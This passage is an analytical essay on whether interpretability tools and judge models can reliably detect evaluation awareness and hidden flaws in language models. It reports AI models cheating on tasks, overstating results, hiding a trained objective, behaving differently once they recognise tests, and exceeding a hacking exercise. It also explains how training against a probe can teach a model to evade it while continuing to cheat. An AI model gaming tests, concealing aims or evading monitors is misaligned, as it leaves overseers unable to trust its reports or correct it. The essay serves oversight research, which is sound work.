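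The researchers first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from coding sessions inside Anthropic, which they took as a rough noise floor. They then ran it on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any awareness of being tested.

The noise floor is uncertain because two flagged sessions out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A test with 6% of its transcripts flagged may therefore be no different from ordinary coding, though the 26% rate on a popular coding benchmark is much harder to attribute to noise. Both of the flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, although nobody was testing the model. The method may therefore respond whenever a model is thinking about tests,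 while an overseer wants to know whether the model thinks it is being tested.

The researchers next changed the activations directly. They compared the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested with those on a matched prompt that didn't, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction while the model worked raised the NLA's readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them, even on two academic question sets where the model never said it was being tested. The prompts stayed the same, so their wording can't explain the change. But the NLA reads the same activations that the researchers altered, so if it can detect the added direction, its readings should change whether or not the direction changed what the model believed about its situation.

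Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. One chemistry exam question with four lettered options became a request from a user who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four substances it was. In all 11 cases, readings for the rewritten prompts were no higher than for the originals, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. A tool that responded only to exam-like wording would also pass this test.

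The results are more convincing together than separately, because a tool's response to exam-like wording alone would not explain the effect of changing the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably conclude that the readings tend to rise and fall with the model's awareness. The coding sessions about evaluations are still a reason to be cautious about what "awareness" means here.

### Why the percentages aren't a scale

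A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time, and the researchers warn against taking it that way. Their rule that one piece of text out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript was arbitrary, and it greatly affects the result. Suppose the NLA mentions a test at one token in a thousand, scattered at random. Reading 50 tokens will then flag about 5% of transcripts, and reading 200 will flag about 18%, even though the model's state is the same in both cases.

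The blackmail test shows that the readings can also be too low. On this evaluation, the only one where the model voiced awareness more than 5% of the time, the NLA's rate was lower than the voiced rate. One cause was that only 50 tokens were sampled from a response that runs to thousands. But the researchers also found that the NLA's text showed no awareness even at tokens right next to the sentence where the model voiced it. A model's written statement that it suspects a test is about as close to a known answer as an overseer can get. The NLA missed some of these cases, so a low reading elsewhere is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

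In Chang's terms, the method is a thermoscope. It can show that awareness went up or down, but it has no fixed points or units. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing the same evaluation before and after a change seems safe enough, but comparing different evaluations is riskier because long and short responses both get 50 tokens, and the blackmail test shows how much that limit can hide.

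The obvious alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole transcript may connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, and it may also lie. They think the NLA has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives one activation at a time. They call this speculation, and the invented details in NLA text are a reason to keep treating it that way.

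Overseers could borrow Regnault's test without knowing any true answers. They could train several NLAs on the same model, varying things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the training texts, and compare their readings on the same transcripts. If one NLA flags 26% of a benchmark and another flags 8%, at most one can be right about the model's rate of awareness. The wide variation between training runs in Bazzani and Mossing's scores for made-up results is discouraging. Close agreement would not prove the readings right, because all the NLAs would have started from descriptions written by Claude, but disagreement would show how much to distrust the numbers.

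### A model with a planted flaw

For some properties, researchers can create test cases whose answers they already know. They train a model to have a hidden fault, then see whether a tool or an investigator can find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, a model that secretly tries to raise its scores by exploiting mistakes in the reward models that grade it.

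They planted the flaw in two stages. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 first read invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, while others could hurt people, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues found that their model also acted on preferences left out of this second stage, so it had apparently learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

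In the original study, four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what the flaw was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the job to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the earlier study. The agent questioned the model, formed hypotheses, and wrote a report. It succeeded if the report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. The researchers ran it with different sets of tools:

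- **Without training data.** Agents with an NLA could find the root cause, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and ran the NLA across the response. The text described the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases.
- **With all the training data.** NLAs improved the success rate here too.
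- **With only the early training data, including the invented documents.** Agents did well just by searching it, and NLAs gave no benefit.

Agents did better with only the early data than with all of it. Those given all of it mostly searched the later training data, apparently because they expected the fault to come from there. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They picked out single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs helped agents explain the habits but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

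The NLA's training texts didn't include the invented documents, so it couldn't have learned about the Oxford study from those texts. But it started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study.

An AI also graded the reports. The researchers thought an earlier version of its instructions led it to give too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a corrective clause. They then adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with two of the researchers on 22 reports, and made no further changes. Evidence from internals deserves credit, but the new clause probably also favours the kind of report that an NLA helps to write.

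### From planted flaws to natural ones

Finding a planted flaw shows that a tool can detect something real. But natural flaws may be very different from planted ones, so the tool may be less reliable at finding them.

The NLA result may not carry over, partly because it depended on the choice of layer. The researchers trained this NLA just before the middle of the network because earlier research had found a component for reward-model bias there. The descriptions from NLAs trained about two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in the researchers' main tests, mentioned some of the model's habits but not the idea behind them. An overseer looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. Running NLAs at many layers would help, but each one is expensive to train and adds more text that could contain false leads.

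The flaw was also unusually easy to describe, because the invented study had given it a name and a list of examples. Once the NLA's text mentioned reward-model bias, the agent could identify the flaw. An accidental flaw might have no name and no description in the training data. Planted flaws can also leave stronger traces than natural ones, as Jakkli and colleagues suspected of the secret words that activation oracles found.

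Another difference is that the agent was told to find the cause of the model's misalignment, so it always had something to find. An overseer with a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so the tool also needs a negative control.

In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave a chatbot a correct chemistry laboratory report and five versions with planted errors. The chatbot caught three of the errors straight away, and the other two after she told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. But it also raised speculative concerns about the correct report, and in one flawed case it recognised an error in the units but kept a conclusion that depended on it. Six conversations are too few to give reliable rates, but someone who tested only the flawed reports would have missed the unfounded concerns about the correct one. An auditing agent needs a similar comparison,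 in which it investigates an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 under the same instructions and someone counts how often it reports a hidden aim.

Temperature also doesn't change in order to mislead a thermometer. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers it a great advantage for science that "nature is honest". Overseers can't count on a model to be honest. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its aim, so their test covers some concealment, but only a kind that people designed. Ordinary training might produce other kinds unintentionally. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game them.

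Researchers can learn from natural cases such as Opus 4.6's replies in Russian and the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its hacking exercise, for which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have the transcripts. They could run their tools on older snapshots of such models to see which tools would have warned of the fault before anyone noticed it. Each natural flaw discovered could then help correct the next generation of tools, much as each thermometer helped correct the next. But a collection of such flaws would be biased, because it would contain only those that somebody had managed to find.

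### What METR made of Anthropic's case

These doubts affect how much confidence anyone can have in a company's overall judgement of its models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report which, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's argument relies partly on the claim that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Some of the support for this claim comes from experience with adversarially designed training processes. Anthropic concludes from this experience only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", and relies on other evidence for the stronger claim.

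METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

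That last point raises a doubt about calibration, because a verdict of "low" is reassuring only if the same methods would have returned "high" for a more dangerous model. Testing the methods on planted flaws is at present the main way to find out. Capabilities are easier to check, because a model either completes a task or fails it. But a model could fail on purpose, and Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities.

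The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which an overseer with only the public version could not have discovered. If people believe the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough harm, that reason will weaken as the models become more capable, whether or not the tools for detecting misalignment have improved.

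## What if the instrument and the model it observes are not independent?

Microscopists who argued about mesosomes could take two things for granted. First, bacteria didn't share the lens's faults, so their features weren't especially likely to be ones the lens showed poorly. Second, bacteria didn't respond to what people believed about them. Osmium changed the cells whether or not the microscopist hoped to see mesosomes, and publishing a picture had no effect on the next batch.

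An overseer who uses one language model to observe another can't assume the two are independent. They may make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text. The observed model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its developers may also keep training it until the readings look good.

### Mistakes that models share

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a plain count of agreements says little about their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the agreement that accuracy doesn't explain. For multiple-choice questions, their formula is

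κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and c_exp is what that chance would be for two independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose each model gets 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.65. If the models agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

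Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

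A judge model can misgrade other models without any favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Judges in their tests therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. An overseer who has an older model grade a newer one should expect it to mark some of the newer model's best answers as wrong.

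Kim and colleagues also found that, on one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99% of the time. Both research teams found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. These correlations come from multiple-choice tests and don't establish why this happens.

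### What a unanimous panel is worth

Consulting several judges instead of one may improve accuracy very little if the judges are not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

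Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of judges is 2.2. Adding judges of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The correct answers in this test were majority opinions among 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a sizeable minority would defend.

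Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors overlap even more among newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, as the errors of such frontier models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

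Mixing strong and weak judges helped more. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. The correlation is low partly because the judges' error rates differ. If one judge errs 11% of the time and another 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.5. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%). An overseer might still want the weaker judges, since their disagreement could point to cases where the strong ones are wrong together.

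A low correlation on one set of examples doesn't guarantee a low correlation on the next. Hossain and colleagues show that when a fault affects only a few judges, the average correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. Overseers have no such set for questions such as whether a model privately thought a conversation was a test. If an NLA, an activation oracle and a judge model all indicate that it did, the overseer can't tell how many independent pieces of evidence the three results provide.

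### A tool copied from the model it reads

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, and so does an activation oracle. The studies of shared errors didn't include such tools, so the nearest figures come from closely related models used as judges or test-takers. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models, one apparently built from the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, two small Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models. The Qwen pair's correlation was still lower than the correlation between frontier models from rival companies, so shared origin isn't the only factor.

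Whether shared errors do harm depends on what the overseer asks. In its hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned wrongly that its targets were simulated. If a tool copied from Mythos 5 read the model's activations and printed "the targets are simulated", it would be reporting the model's state correctly, and the overseer would only have to avoid taking the output as a fact about the targets. If the same copy had to judge whether the attack was acceptable, it might be persuaded by the bad reasoning.

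A verbalizer copied from the model it describes can also give correct answers that don't come from the activation. When the activation doesn't settle a question, the verbalizer fills in something plausible, which probably resembles what the original model would think. These guesses would often be correct, but they would fail where the model has changed since the copying, which is often where an overseer most needs a reading. Li and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their tests with invented people, where the tools supplied facts that only the describing model had learned.

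### Subjects that notice the experiment

Psychologists have long worked with subjects that respond to being studied. *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter* (Feest, 2022) quotes a 1933 remark that such subjects "have minds of their own". Feest uses "reactivity" for any tendency to react, whereas many writers use it only for changes caused by knowing about the study. Feest prefers the broader sense because experiments also depend on reactions. A memory test, for example, works only if people respond to the instructions. The experimenter therefore has to produce the reactions relevant to the question and prevent the others.

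Feest's main example began in 1988, when Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people to hold a pen in their teeth, which tightens the muscles used in smiling, or in their lips, which doesn't. The researchers said the study was about coping with an impaired hand. People with the pen in their teeth rated cartoons as slightly funnier, which suggested that a smile can make people more amused even if they don't realise they are smiling. In 2016, researchers in 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and didn't find the effect, but they had told participants that a camera was filming them. Another team then ran the experiment with and without that announcement, and the effect appeared only without it.

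For Feest, an experimental artifact is a conclusion that researchers draw because they wrongly think their data are reliable for that purpose. The filmed participants' ratings accurately recorded how funny they said the cartoons were, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that smiling never affects amusement. Similarly, Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time after reading that it was in a benchmark. This is a sound measurement of its behaviour in an announced benchmark, but an overseer's conclusion that the model cheats 7% of the time in ordinary work would be an artifact.

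peralice came close to drawing that sort of conclusion. On a set of tasks designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. peralice wondered at first whether Anthropic had solved the problem. But on a public coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated too, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders and overstated its results about as often as Opus 5.5. The designed tasks may simply have been easier to recognise.

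Other 2026 evidence suggests that many AI models recognize when they are being tested. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports the same finding for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which a group called Neo Research examined. In December the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. An AI system is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. The report concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

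*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or how often it changed its behaviour. The report also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had been told about a monitor. The OpenAI result most closely resembles the camera in the 2016 experiment, because telling the agents about the monitor left less reasoning to observe.

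cheema makes this distinction with the term "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not one recognises a test. A model could recognise every test and still be invariant, and its test results would then be a fair guide to its conduct elsewhere. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

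A model won't necessarily behave better when it thinks it is being tested, because it may treat real people worse if it takes them for part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies after replaying Mythos 5's hacking exercise. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, since a model that is often wrong about what is simulated could make the same mistake outside a test and act on it.

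### The diamond and the camera

A model that recognises a test changes its behaviour within one conversation, but training can change the model itself. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu use a thought experiment to show what happens when training rewards a good instrument reading.

An AI system operates the locks and defences of a vault that holds a diamond. The owners can't understand the system's plans, so they watch the diamond through a camera and train the system to carry out plans that end with the diamond in view. The system could keep thieves out, or it could let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. Both plans produce the same footage and earn the same reward, so the training can't favour the plan that protects the diamond.

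The system may still represent the theft somewhere in its activations, because predicting the footage requires predicting what the thief will do. Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to extract that information. The owners could train a second model, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the first system's internals. They would train it on cases where they already know the answer.

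Two different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. One translates what the system represents about the diamond, while the other works out and reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They disagree only when the footage is misleading, and the owners have no examples of that kind with known answers, because they would have been fooled. Collecting more of the examples they do have won't show which reporter they've trained. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the translator, and for each one could imagine a case in which it would fail.

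An NLA has some features of both reporters. Its warm start trains it on Claude's guesses, which is close to teaching it what an informed reader would believe. Joint training then gives the verbalizer an incentive to go beyond the text, as it did with the secret words. But a reader's guess about the model's state may be good enough for the reconstructor even when it is wrong.

### Training until the needle points the right way

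The owners could add more cameras, or a probe that detects representations of theft. These would help as long as the owners only looked at them. If they also trained the system to produce good readings, the new instruments would have the same problem as the first camera.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and a probe reads only the first. When the model is about to cheat, the activation is (0.8, 0), and later layers respond to the first number by producing the cheating answer. The developers add a penalty proportional to the probe's score. This penalty pushes the first number down but doesn't depend on the second. Training can eliminate the penalty by making the model stop cheating, or by changing the activation to (0, 0.8) and making the later layers respond to the second number instead. The probe reads zero in both cases, but if cheating still earns a reward on the task, the second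 solution scores better.

The effect on an overseer's evidence can be large. Suppose a company has 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden flaw, and a tool that flags 90% of the flawed models and 5% of the sound ones. If the company discards every model the tool flags, 855 sound models and 10 flawed ones remain. A model that passes has about a 1% chance of being flawed, down from 10% before the screening.

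Suppose the company instead trains each flagged model until it passes. The training removes the flaw from half of the 90 flawed models that were flagged, and in the rest it only stops the tool from detecting the flaw. All 1,000 models then pass, and 55 of them, or 5.5%, are flawed. The company has fewer flawed models than it started with, but running the tool again would not help an overseer identify them.

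Giacomo Morpurgo adjusted his apparatus until it measured whole charges, but his adjustments did not change the particles. Training a model against an instrument's reading changes the model, so an instrument that was accurate on the original model can become inaccurate even if no one alters it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that models penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning.

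*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper about models' written reasoning, calls this kind of access fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The same advice applies to activations. It needn't rule out all training that involves a reading. Dingeto's method, for instance, trains a model to keep chosen facts readable whatever those facts are, so it rewards accurate readings rather than favourable ones. Developers can also apply pressure indirectly. If they never train on a tool's output but revise their training data until the tool stops reporting problems, their selection still favours models whose problems the tool can't detect.

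### What no microscopist had

People who study neural networks have advantages that make up for some of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers with a model's weights can record every number exactly, repeat a calculation perfectly and change any part of it at any moment. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

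Researchers can test a model for reactivity by running it twice from the same weights, text and random numbers, changing only the line that mentions a benchmark. Any difference in the output must come from that line, though it takes further runs to find out whether its meaning or its wording was responsible. Psychologists can't do this with people, because no one can be a first-time participant in the pen experiment twice, once with a camera and once without.

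Software can also record activations without changing the model's calculation, so the model cannot detect the recording during that run. It might still have learned from its training data that companies read activations, but covert reading at least avoids the reaction that OpenAI saw when agents learned of a monitor.

Intervention offers some protection against shared errors because its results can be counted without relying on a second model's judgment. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", they could check whether Opus 4.6 answered with an odd or an even number without using a judge model. To check for the effects of training pressure, developers can save snapshots of a model and keep one tool out of the training process entirely. If a probe's score falls while the reserved tool keeps finding the same problem, the probe has probably stopped measuring it. The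 reserved tool stays useful only as long as its results don't guide the training.

Most of these advantages require access to the model's weights. An outside tester who can only send prompts can't record activations or restart a model from a chosen point. Even the developer can't exactly repeat a run on the live internet, because it depends on websites and people that change. This is one reason Järviniemi and colleagues had to study the hacking incident in simulated replications.

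A researcher who can read every number in a model may also still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that predicts a model's outputs from one whose steps match the model's activations at each layer. Two programs can give the same sums although one adds digit by digit and the other looks up stored answers, and only their intermediate steps tell them apart. With full access, a researcher can check every step of an explanation that is precise enough to predict the numbers there. An NLA's paragraph predicts an activation only through the NLA's reconstructor, and only at the layer the NLA was trained on. More detailed explanations may be possible, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the whole effort rests on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn.
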